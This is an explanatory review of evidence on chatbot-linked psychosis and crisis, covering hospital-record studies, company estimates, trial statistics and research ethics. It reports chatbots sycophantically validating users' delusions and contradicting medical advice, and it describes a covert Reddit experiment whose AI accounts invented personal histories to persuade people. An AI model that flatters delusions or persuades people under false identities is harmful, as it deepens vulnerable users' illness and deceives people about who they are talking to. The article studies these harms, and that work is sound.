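People with emerging delusions reach psychiatric clinics, and researchers have begun searching medical records for patients whose chatbot use seemed to make them worse. Because the researchers start from a known number of patients, they can calculate how common such cases are among them, which isn't possible from a collection of lawsuits. AI companies hold far more evidence, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published estimates of how often their users' conversations contain signs of a crisis.

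### Cases in hospital records

"AI psychosis" is a popular name for psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions) that begins or worsens while a person is using a chatbot. It is not a diagnosis. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) looked for cases in the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The researchers searched for AI-related keywords in notes written between December 2022, just after ChatGPT's launch, and April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, then read the notes to remove accidental keyword matches.

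Of the 215,712 patients who had received mental health care, 73 remained. The researchers judged that chatbot use had worsened the psychosis of 28 of them. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used a chatbot harmlessly, for example to look up recipes. The rate of AI psychosis was therefore:

28 ÷ 215,712 ≈ 0.013%, or about 1 in 7,700

This rate does not measure the risk of using a chatbot. The 215,712 patients include everyone treated for depression, anxiety and other conditions, but only those with a psychotic disorder could count as cases. If, for illustration, 3% of the patients had such a disorder, the rate among them would be about 1 in 230.

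The total also includes patients who never used a chatbot. Surveys cited in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* suggest that roughly 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for their mental health, but there are hardly any estimates for psychiatric patients. If a quarter of Vanderbilt's patients had used chatbots this way, and all 28 cases came from that group, the rate within it would be about 1 in 1,900.

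The search would also have missed many cases, because a patient had to seek care at this medical center and mention the chatbot, and a clinician had to write it down. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, an earlier version of the study, reports that the researchers excluded patients whose primary diagnosis did not include psychosis. A depressed teenager who discussed suicide with a chatbot would therefore not have counted, so the rate leaves out cases like Adam Raine's. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, adds that some patients tell their doctors they use a chatbot but not what they have told it.

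Other features of the study could have made the rate too high. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that Vanderbilt's clinicians began the search after noticing more patients with AI-related delusions. A hospital that investigates because it has seen cases will tend to have more of them than one chosen at random. The researchers also had to infer from the notes that a chatbot had made a patient worse, and the notes cannot show how the patient would have done without it.

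Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) reports that John Torous, a psychiatrist at a Boston hospital, read about AI psychosis in the news and expected a wave of patients that never came. His experience is still compatible with Vanderbilt's 28 cases over more than 40 months. That is fewer than one a month across the whole medical center, so most clinicians there could have gone years without seeing one.

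### The Danish records

The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and his colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients in the public psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region. They looked for "chatbot," "ChatGPT" and twenty likely misspellings in notes written from September 2022 to June 2025. These terms appeared in the notes of 126 patients, and for 38 of them the notes were compatible with harm from a chatbot. The most common possible harm was delusions (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five).

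The Danish rate is about 1 in 1,400 for any kind of harm and 1 in 4,900 for delusions alone. The delusion rate is better to compare with Vanderbilt's 1 in 7,700, and the two are fairly close for studies with different patients, search terms and criteria. But neither measures how often such harm occurs, because neither hospital system routinely asked patients about chatbots.

Østergaard calls the 38 patients "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*, because the search could find only what staff had written down. The same limit applies to the 32 patients whose notes described seemingly constructive uses of chatbots, such as understanding their symptoms or feeling less lonely. Clinicians probably have more reason to record that a chatbot reinforced a delusion than that it kept a patient company, so these counts cannot show whether harm or benefit is more common.

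### Who the patients were

The 28 Vanderbilt patients had a median age of 27.5, and 19 of them were male. For 17 of them (61%), the chatbot use appeared in the notes from their first episode of psychosis. The share in a first episode was 18% among patients who had used chatbots harmlessly and 29% among those with delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that early psychosis is confusing and that people going through it are "hungry for answers." A chatbot will supply answers at any hour. Someone who has had schizophrenia for ten years may already have an explanation for their symptoms and a doctor to call.

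The way clinicians question patients could also explain part of the difference. They probably ask more questions when a patient first becomes psychotic, including about the patient's recent activities, so they may be more likely to learn about a chatbot's role then. The comparison is small, with only 17 patients in the harmless-use group.

Most of the 28 had been in treatment before, even though many were having their first psychotic episode. Of the 28, 57% had previously been in a psychiatric hospital and 89% had taken psychiatric medication. They did not differ significantly from the other two groups in these respects. But the search covered only people who had received mental health care, so it could not show how many people without earlier problems become psychotic while using a chatbot.

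The researchers also sorted the cases by the part the chatbot seemed to play, using categories that Torous and two co-authors had proposed.

| Role of the chatbot | Meaning | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | Worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 (64%) |
| Object | Became the subject of the delusion | 6 (21%) |
| Catalyst | Set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 (11%) |
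| Co-author | Developed a harmful story with the patient over many exchanges | 0 |
| None of these | | 1 (4%) |

Only three patients were in the catalyst category, so the researchers must have thought that at least 14 of the 17 first episodes were not cases of a chatbot setting off psychosis in a previously healthy person. Psychosis often develops over months, with changes in sleep and mood before any clear delusion, and a person can start using a chatbot during that time.

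These categories are hard to apply to hospital notes. To tell an amplifier from a catalyst, a rater must know whether symptoms began before the conversations, and patients and families may misremember this. The absence of co-authors is even less informative, because recognizing one requires reading the conversation. In the Stanford chat logs, which researchers did read, some chatbots introduced ideas that users then adopted.

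### Cases after GPT-4o's release

Of the 28 cases, 24 appeared in the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That model became known for sycophancy, so it is tempting to blame it for the increase. The search covered about 17 months before the release and 23 months after it:

before: 4 ÷ 17 ≈ 0.24 cases a month

after: 24 ÷ 23 ≈ 1.04 cases a month

The monthly rate therefore rose more than fourfold, but the number of ChatGPT users also grew. OpenAI reported about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. If every user had the same small risk throughout, this eightfold growth could explain the rise in cases without any change in the model.

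Clinicians also became more likely to ask about chatbots as news coverage grew. Østergaard thinks greater awareness among staff explains part of a similar increase in the Danish notes. ChatGPT was the recorded product in only 15 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, and some of those patients may have used a later model than GPT-4o, which OpenAI replaced as ChatGPT's default in August 2025.

Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot show that GPT-4o caused the increase. The Stanford replays are better evidence about the model itself, because GPT-4o endorsed delusions far more often in them than some later models did. To show that this difference also affected patients, researchers would need the number of cases per user for each model.

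### Signs of crisis in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the percentages of users who show signs of a crisis in a given week. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts some of these percentages into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users. The table does this for all three percentages.

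| Sign in a user's conversations that week | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show more than one sign, so adding the rows together would count some people more than once. OpenAI does not appear to have published new estimates since October 2025.

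The weekly figures also don't measure how many people are affected over a year. The annual share would be 0.07% if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, and about 3.6% (52 × 0.07%) if entirely different people did each week. The true share must lie between the two, and OpenAI could calculate it from its records.

False alarms are another problem when the thing being counted is rare. OpenAI says it has to accept some of them in order to catch a useful share of the real cases. Suppose that 300 of every million users really show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags just 0.05% of everyone else would flag:

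240 real cases + 500 false alarms = 740 people, or about 0.07%

The total would match OpenAI's estimate, even though two thirds of the people flagged would have shown no such signs. These error rates are invented, and OpenAI has not published its own. People could check the flagged conversations, but Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

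Most of the people flagged are probably not in a long delusional spiral. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT received 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, according to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, so about 1.8 million messages a week would show such signs. That is about three for each of the 560,000 people flagged, although a few people could have hundreds, and both percentages are rounded.

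### Distorted beliefs in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) also looked at what the chatbot did. The study analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, Claude models rated the conversations, and the researchers saw only summaries of groups of similar ones.

The researchers looked for disempowerment, their term for when a person comes to hold false beliefs, makes moral judgments that are not really their own, or acts against their own values. They could usually measure only the potential for it. About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe "reality distortion potential", where Claude, for example, confirmed a delusion or gave the user fabricated information. About 1 in 300 contained signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance because of an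 acute crisis.

In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million, users also appeared to have adopted a distorted belief or acted on one. The researchers call this "actualized" reality distortion. In one group of about 50 conversations, users accepted conspiracy theories, believed they were under surveillance or thought a dead person was stalking them. Some sent confrontational messages or ended relationships, and most expressed no regret. A separate 0.018% of conversations showed signs that a user had acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

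Claude rarely made things up outright in the conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential. Most often, users asked for validation, received it and built on it, and the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on. This supports the idea of a feedback loop, and the evidence comes from ordinary users, whereas the Stanford logs came only from people who had reported harm. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, much as participants in the sycophancy experiments preferred chatbots that agreed with them.

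Sharma and colleagues think their rates of actual harm are probably too low, because people may act on a chatbot's advice without mentioning it in the conversation. But the rates could also be too high. In tests, over 95% of the model's severity ratings were within one level of a human's, so some moderate conversations could still have been rated severe. Because fewer than one conversation in a thousand is severe, even a low rate of such errors could account for much of the total.

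A rate per conversation is also hard to convert into a rate per person. Participants in the basic-income trial had about 65 conversations each over eight weeks. If actualized reality distortion occurred at random in 0.048% of conversations, about 3% of people with that many conversations would experience it at least once. The true share is probably much lower, because one person with a persistent delusion may account for many of the affected conversations.

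### Signs of crisis without harm from the chatbot

The similarity between the Vanderbilt figure of 0.013% and OpenAI's figures of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages is mostly a coincidence, although Bergson and colleagues write that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's. The Vanderbilt figure is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of users in one week and of messages. OpenAI also counted people who showed signs of psychosis or mania for any reason, while Bergson and colleagues counted only patients whom a chatbot seemed to have made worse.

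Many of ChatGPT's users would be ill even if the chatbot had never existed. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly 1 in 300 people worldwide. If it were as common among ChatGPT's weekly users:

800,000,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 2.7 million people

People with schizophrenia may be less likely than others to use ChatGPT, and many have no symptoms in a given week. Even so, this number is nearly five times OpenAI's estimate of 560,000, so OpenAI could have arrived at that estimate even if ChatGPT caused no harm.

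A user who writes about suicide may receive the number of a crisis line from the chatbot and call it. OpenAI's 0.15% would include both that user and someone the chatbot had encouraged to die. To count harms, researchers would have to establish that each person got worse and would have done better without the chatbot or with a different reply.

OpenAI says that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations by about 65%. That figure measures ChatGPT's behavior, not whether its users fared any better.

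### Why trials would miss effects this rare

The trial in which Velez and colleagues studied covert arguments about basic income had 3,160 participants. If each had the same 1-in-7,700 chance of becoming a case as Vanderbilt's patients, the expected number of cases would be:

3,160 ÷ 7,700 ≈ 0.4

and the chance of seeing none at all would be:

(1 − 1/7,700)^3,160 ≈ 0.66

The trial would therefore have about a 66% chance of having no cases. The chance of no cases among the 1,422 people who used the covertly persuasive chatbot would be 83%. A common statistical rule of thumb is that if none of n people are harmed, the true rate is probably below 3/n. Finding no cases among 3,160 people would rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,050, more than seven times Vanderbilt's rate.

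Seeing one case would not settle the matter either, because people also become psychotic for other reasons. Researchers would have to show that cases were more common in the chatbot group than in the control group. Suppose they wanted an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level. For rare outcomes, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

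Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the control and chatbot groups, and 7.85 follows from the chosen error rates. If the chatbot doubled the rate from 1 in 7,700 to 2 in 7,700, this simplifies to:

7.85 × 3 × 7,700 ≈ 180,000 people per group

With 360,000 participants altogether, the researchers would expect about 24 cases in the control group and 47 in the chatbot group.

Average scores are even less useful for finding rare effects, because a very large shift of 3 SD in one person in 1,000 moves the average by only 0.003 SD. The table compares the trial sizes that different goals would require.

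| Goal | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| A 95% chance of seeing at least one case, at 1 in 7,700 | About 23,000 |
| Detecting a doubling from 1 in 1,000 | About 23,500 |
| Detecting a doubling from 1 in 7,700 | About 180,000 |
| Detecting an average shift of 0.003 SD | About 1.7 million |

Counting the people who got much worse therefore requires far fewer participants than comparing averages, but still far more than any of the multi-week trials enrolled. These calculations assume that nobody drops out and that researchers recognize every case, which would take clinical interviews as well as surveys.

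Vanderbilt's rate of 1 in 7,700 comes from psychiatric patients over about 176 weeks, so it does not transfer directly to a trial. If their risk were spread evenly over that time, an eight-week trial of 3,160 people at the same risk would have about 0.02 expected cases and a 98% chance of seeing none. Members of the general public are presumably at lower risk, which would make cases rarer still. But the records missed an unknown number of cases, and many of the patients may never have used a chatbot, so the risk for heavy users could be much higher. The arithmetic shows only that we should expect no severe reactions in the existing trials, whether or not chatbots cause them.

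### Selection into heavy use

Trials are too small to detect rare, severe harm, so most evidence about it comes from people who chose how much to use a chatbot. In the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, for example, people who chose to talk longer ended up lonelier. Such a link can reflect reverse causation, in which loneliness leads people to talk longer.

Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), has a patient with bipolar disorder who takes many showers at the start of a manic episode. The showers are an early sign of mania, not a cause. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, he suggests that heavy chatbot use may sometimes be the same kind of sign. A manic person may sleep very little, have racing thoughts and want to talk when everyone else is in bed, and a chatbot is available all night.

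An invented example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose 100 people in a town of 10,000 are having a manic episode, and chatbots have no effect on mania. Mania makes people talkative, so 20 of the 100 use a chatbot for hours a day, compared with 99 of the other 9,900.

manic share of heavy users: 20 ÷ 119 ≈ 17%

manic share of everyone else: 80 ÷ 9,881 ≈ 0.8%

Heavy users would be about twenty times as likely as everyone else to be manic, so a survey might make chatbots look dangerous.

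A third factor may also cause both the heavy use and the illness. UCSF (2026) describes a woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. ChatGPT told her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and reassured her that she was not crazy. She had been awake for several days, took prescribed stimulants and was prone to magical thinking. Stimulants and lack of sleep can contribute to psychosis, and they also give a person more waking hours to spend with a chatbot.

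Dated records could help establish whether heavy chatbot use or symptoms came first. Sarma and his colleagues are inviting patients at UCSF's clinics to share their chat logs and will compare them with the patients' medical histories. If a patient's chatbot use rises only after the first symptoms, it is less likely to have triggered the illness. But heavy use that comes first could still be an early symptom, because a person may become restless and sleepless before anyone notices a delusion.

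### Selection into particular topics

People who spend the same number of hours with a chatbot can face very different risks depending on what they talk about. In the Claude conversations, software development made up about 40% of use, and fewer than 1% of those conversations had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

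People's state of mind affects what they ask about. Someone who suspects that the neighbors are watching them will ask about the neighbors, which gives the chatbot an opportunity to validate the suspicion. Rates of disempowerment potential also rose with signs of vulnerability, emotional attachment and dependence on Claude. People who show these signs may be easier to mislead, but distressed people also bring up subjects on which a chatbot can more easily mislead them, and the Claude data don't show how much each factor contributes.

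Changes in what people discuss can also look like changes in the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Personal topics made up a growing share of these conversations, but the rate also rose within the riskiest topics, so the shift in topics does not explain the whole increase. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. The increase was steepest around the release of new Claude models, but it was too gradual for the releases alone to explain it.

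### Selection into being reported

The cases that reach the public are filtered further, because relatives, lawyers and journalists mostly pass on the worst outcomes. The psychiatrist Alexandre Hudon and his colleagues analyzed 71 news articles describing 36 mental health crises linked to chatbots. He writes in Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* that suicide accounted for more than half of the cases whose severity was clear. The articles cited formal clinical or police records for only one of the 36 cases, and they did not consistently mention other possible causes, such as earlier mental illness or drug use.

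The Vanderbilt records contain 28 cases from a single medical center, nearly as many as Hudon's team found in news coverage from around the world. The definitions differ, but the comparison suggests that most cases never reach the press. Those that do are probably unusually severe, so they are a poor guide to what typically happens when a chatbot worsens someone's illness.

Hospital records have the opposite bias, because they overrepresent people who survived and accepted treatment. People who die before seeing a psychiatrist may appear only in the news, and those who recover at home may appear in neither source, so combining the two would not produce a representative sample.

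### Why selection does not acquit the chatbot

Even if everyone in the crisis cases was vulnerable beforehand, the chatbot may still have harmed them. Peanuts are harmless to most people, but they still cause allergic reactions in people who already have the allergy. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) similarly propose that a user's vulnerability and habits of use combine with the chatbot's sycophancy and false information to contribute to the delusion.

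Suppose 1,000 people with early signs of psychosis talk to a chatbot at night. If the chatbot gently questions their suspicions, 300 of them develop a full delusion, compared with 400 if it agrees. All 400 were already unwell, and three quarters of them would have become delusional even with the questioning chatbot. The agreeable chatbot still caused 100 additional cases, but nobody could identify those 100 by examining the patients.

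This example also leaves out harm to the other 300, whose illness the chatbot might have brought on earlier or made more severe, which Sarma calls exacerbation. He thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no risk factors, but he is not certain. At Vanderbilt, amplifiers outnumbered catalysts by six to one, which fits his view, although the hospital searched only the records of people already in mental health care.

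Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties who became manic and delusional after using drugs. The chatbot did not start the episode, but excerpts from his conversations indicate that it supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. A patient who believes a chatbot over his doctors may refuse treatment and stay ill for longer.

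Distress and chatbot use can also increase each other. An anxious person may talk to a chatbot late into the night, lose sleep, feel worse and talk for longer the following night. Even if the illness came first, the chatbot could still be responsible for how severe it became.

Researchers can learn more from changes that users do not choose. When a company changes its chatbot for everyone on the same day, people do not suddenly become more or less vulnerable, so self-selection could not easily explain a sharp change in new cases soon afterwards. OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 was such a change. If it prevented harm, hospitals should have seen fewer new cases among ChatGPT users in the following months, but no similar drop among users of other chatbots. To test this, hospitals would need to ask every patient with psychosis which chatbot they use and when they started.

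## What research ethics rules allow experimenters to test

No researcher has randomly assigned people with emerging delusions to a chatbot that agrees with them, and research ethics rules make it unlikely that anyone will. These rules protect participants, but they also limit which conversations an experiment can include. Some differences between the experiments and the crisis cases therefore result from researchers following the rules.

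### Consent, risk and exemption

American research ethics is based on *The Belmont Report*, which a national commission published in 1979 after the public learned that government doctors had left hundreds of Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis. The commission set out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part, and giving extra protection to those less able to decide. Beneficence means avoiding harm and making sure the likely benefits justify the risks. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly.

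The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) applies to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. A committee called an institutional review board, usually at the researchers' own university, must normally approve such a study before it starts.

Participants must normally give informed consent. Researchers tell them the study's purpose, length and risks, and that they can leave at any time. A review board can let researchers withhold some of this information if the risk is minimal and the study wouldn't be feasible otherwise. Researchers then usually debrief participants by explaining what they withheld and why. SIUE's *Minimal Risk*, a university guide to the regulations, defines risk as minimal if the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than in daily life or a routine physical or psychological examination.

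Many persuasion studies qualify as exempt, so they don't need a full board review. One exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions," which must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to cause participants significant lasting harm. Researchers must also have no reason to think participants will find them offensive or embarrassing (regulations reproduced by Fresno State). All participants must be adults, according to guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2017). Researchers can use deception under this exemption only if participants agree in advance to be misled or left unaware of the study's purpose.

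Vulnerable people get further protection. A child can normally take part only with a parent's permission. Under Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions*, reviewers should consider whether anyone in the intended population might be unable to consent or might find the research harmful. A study does not qualify for the exemption if someone else has to consent for a participant.

Riskier studies often have stopping rules, which set in advance when researchers will withdraw a participant or end the trial. Researchers might end a trial after a certain number of serious reactions, or as soon as one group is clearly doing worse.

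### Why no board would approve an attempt to cause a crisis

Suppose a researcher wanted a chatbot to spend several months endorsing every suspicion that 1,000 volunteers expressed, to see how many became delusional. The volunteers could lose their jobs, families or lives, and any benefit would go to other people.

Ethics boards sometimes approve studies that make healthy people temporarily unwell. For example, some researchers give volunteers ketamine, a drug that can cause symptoms resembling psychosis. The drug wears off within hours, and doctors are present throughout. But a delusion that develops during a chatbot experiment may persist after the researchers switch the chatbot off, and no treatment reliably ends a delusion within hours.

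Consent would also protect these volunteers less than it protects most participants. The right to leave a study helps people who can tell that it is harming them, but someone who comes to believe that a chatbot has revealed a suppressed truth may want to continue. That person may also treat the debriefing as part of the cover-up.

An experiment that tried to induce suicidal thinking would be even harder to justify, because its worst outcome is irreversible. If the chatbot led one person in 500 to attempt suicide, a treatment group of 1,000 would include about two such attempts. Researchers would need many more attempts to measure the effect precisely, so the trial could not succeed scientifically without harming a large number of people.

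### How safeguards change what a trial can find

The 2024 conspiracy-belief experiments posed few of these problems. Costello and colleagues showed participants a consent screen saying that participation was voluntary and that the researchers might share participants' data with identifying details removed. MIT's review committee judged the experiments minimal risk and exempt. Each participant was an adult who had one short conversation, usually with a chatbot that argued for the truth. These features made the experiments easy to approve, but they meant the experiments did not test teenagers, long exposure or a chatbot that validates false beliefs.

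The eight-week study of covert arguments needed more safeguards. Velez and colleagues told participants at the start that they might encounter persuasive information, but not that the chatbot would argue about basic income. The review boards at Yale and Columbia deemed the study exempt. The researchers list the disclosure as a limitation, citing research in which warnings about AI made the AI less persuasive. By contrast, Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork without being told that it might influence him.

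Velez and colleagues also built a system that alerted them instantly to sensitive or unsafe exchanges, so that they could respond if, for example, a participant started writing about suicide. Raine's parents allege that his conversations continued for months without anyone stepping in. A trial with live alerts cannot measure the effects of conversations in which nobody intervenes, although the lack of intervention may be what makes them dangerous.

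Before their trial of personalization, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a two-day pilot with 119 people and read the conversations. They found no major problems, but the model escalated the emotional content in some conversations. So they had to rewrite its instructions for every group, including the control group, and they tested the change internally before starting the trial.

Before the main trial, the chatbot's developers tried to remove emotional escalation, one of the behaviors that most worry researchers. This was a sensible precaution, but it means that the trial cannot show what escalation does to people over five days, and its mild average effects apply to a chatbot already modified to avoid it. The pilot is still useful evidence because it shows that escalation can appear within two days in conversations about ordinary relationships.

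In the British trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, Kirk and colleagues gave participants educational resources every week, and at the end explained the purpose of the research and gave advice on relationships with AI. People who use companion chatbots outside a study have no researcher to offer a second point of view. Kirk and colleagues note that they studied the general population and that the effects on vulnerable users could be worse.

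Debriefing limits what researchers can learn about lasting harm, as it did when Costello and colleagues corrected the conspiracy beliefs their chatbots had promoted. Participants in the DeepMind trial could also have their data deleted, and one person who had not finished the trial did. In a more distressing trial, the people who withdrew their data might be those it had affected most.

Stopping rules would have a similar effect, because a researcher who ends someone's participation at the first sign of a delusion may prevent a crisis and then be able to record only the early sign. The absence of crises in a well-protected trial therefore does not show that the same chatbot would be safe without the protections.

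### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers ran one experiment without participants' consent on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million users. Members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a symbol called a delta to comments that change their view.

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the forum. Their draft report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the system worked:

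1. A language model excluded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. A computer randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three versions of the AI. The generic version received only the post. The personalized version also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from up to 100 of the author's earlier posts and comments. The researchers had trained the third version on comments that had won deltas in the past.
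3. The AI drafted 16 replies, and a language model chose one by comparing them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament.
4. A researcher checked replies for harmful content, and an account posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

The personalized version earned a delta on 18.0% of posts, the generic version on 16.8% and the third version on 9.0%. Of the human comments in the forum, 2.7% earned one. The small gap between the personalized and generic versions could easily be due to chance, and it is consistent with the small effect of personal data in the British political experiments.

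The comparison with humans is weaker than the comparison among versions, because the experiment did not randomly assign human commenters to posts. The AI also posted the best of 16 drafts, while the human comments included careless ones. But the personalized version did better than about 98% of experienced users who had already earned at least 30 deltas, so careless comments do not explain the whole gap.

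The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analyzed only 478, because the others were later deleted. If the three groups were about equal in size, roughly 70 of the 478 posts led to a delta. Suppose none of the deleted posts would have:

70 ÷ 1,061 ≈ 6.6%

That rate would still be more than twice the human rate, but less than half the rate for the posts the researchers kept. Users also award deltas as a public courtesy in a forum where people ask for counterarguments. Nobody checked whether the users still held their new views a week later.

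### The reaction and the fate of the results

Some of the AI accounts had invented personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* gives examples from more than 1,700 comments. One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another to be a Black man criticizing Black Lives Matter, and a third to work at a domestic violence shelter. Some of the persuasion was manipulation, because users had no way of knowing that the experience behind an argument was made up. The researchers did not randomize these claims, so the results cannot show how much the claims affected persuasion.

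The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told users on April 26. The CMV Mod Team (2025) writes in *META* that the ethics committee had authorized arguments based on users' values, and that the researchers switched to personalized arguments without consulting the committee again. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to oppose publication. Reddit banned the accounts. It also threatened legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

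The university's ethics committee had seen the plan in April 2024. It called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. According to a university official in Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), this advice was not binding. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and said its committee would review such studies more strictly.

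Responsibility for the experiment was also in dispute. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university said the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the experiment. The researchers first defended their work as important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, but later apologized. They decided not to publish the results and took the draft offline, though copies remain available.

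The university had told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that the findings were important enough to publish. But in a post quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" and said it had caused harm. Neither side had measurements of harm, because the researchers had not asked users how they were doing before or after the experiment.

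### What the researchers gained and lost without consent

The researchers gained a realistic setting. Users chose their own topics, received no payment and did not know that anyone was studying them. According to the draft, users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments, though some may have suspected it without saying so. An experiment that announced AI comments in advance could not have tested whether users would raise this concern on their own, and suspicion might have reduced the number of deltas.

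However, researchers who hide from participants cannot ask about their health, follow up with them or offer help. They also cannot know whether a user is a child or in the middle of a crisis. Retraction Watch quotes a Bluesky post by Sara Gilbert, research director at a Cornell University lab that studies online communities. She asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose without that trust. Such a loss of trust would also affect people who never saw the comments.

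The experiment was also no closer to the crisis cases in most respects. The AI argued against opinions that people had volunteered for debate, usually in a few comments, and formed no lasting bond with them. Participants had less reason to be suspicious because they had not been asked for consent, but the experiment still lacked months of exposure and a chatbot that agreed with the user.

Researchers could have learned some of this by other means. The moderators noted that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. This deceives nobody, but it cannot show whether the original poster would have changed their mind. Researchers could also have recruited forum members who agreed to receive undisclosed AI comments at some point over several months. These volunteers might have been more suspicious than usual, but they could have answered questions afterwards.

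### Ethically acceptable alternatives

Simulated users let researchers test dangerous conversations without exposing a real person to them. Some have replayed the logs of delusional users to newer models. This method shows how a chatbot behaves, but its main weakness is that it doesn't show how a person would respond.

Even a chatbot's behavior can be hard to predict from replayed conversations. Before their trial, Velez and colleagues replayed the opening messages of real conversations to see how often the chatbot would mention basic income. On 100 new messages, it did so in 30% of conversations when told to argue in favor and 23% when told to argue against. In the first week of real use, it mentioned basic income to 29% of participants in the first group and 16% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that the replays, which covered short exchanges, understated the gap.

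**Trials can randomly assign people a safeguard instead of a harm.** One group uses an ordinary chatbot and another uses the same chatbot with a warning, a limit on session length or a rule against endorsing delusions, so nobody gets a chatbot worse than the one already on sale. Velez and colleagues cite the example of Reed Orchinik and David Rand, who found that a brief lesson in AI literacy helped protect people against political persuasion by AI.

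This design measures how much harm the safeguard prevents, which may be less than the harm the chatbot causes. It also needs an enormous sample when the outcome is rare. Suppose a safeguard halves a risk of 1 in 7,700, the rate of AI psychosis among Vanderbilt's patients. By the approximation used earlier for rare outcomes, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires:

7.85 × 1.5 × 7,700 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 360,000 people per group

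That is twice as many as researchers would need to detect a doubling of the same risk.

**Clinical trials** can include people at higher risk, so they need fewer participants. In 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College reported a trial of Therabot, a chatbot they had designed for therapy. The 210 participants were adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, who either used Therabot for four weeks or were put on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations and could intervene. The trial shows that an ethics board may accept vulnerable participants when the treatment could help them and staff supervise its use. However, testing a supervised therapy chatbot provides little evidence about the effects of an unsupervised one that flatters its users, and trials of this kind often exclude people who are actively psychotic or suicidal.

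Natural experiments use changes that would have happened anyway. OpenAI released an unusually sycophantic version of GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. Researchers could compare hospital admissions before, during and after those days without exposing anyone to the model themselves.

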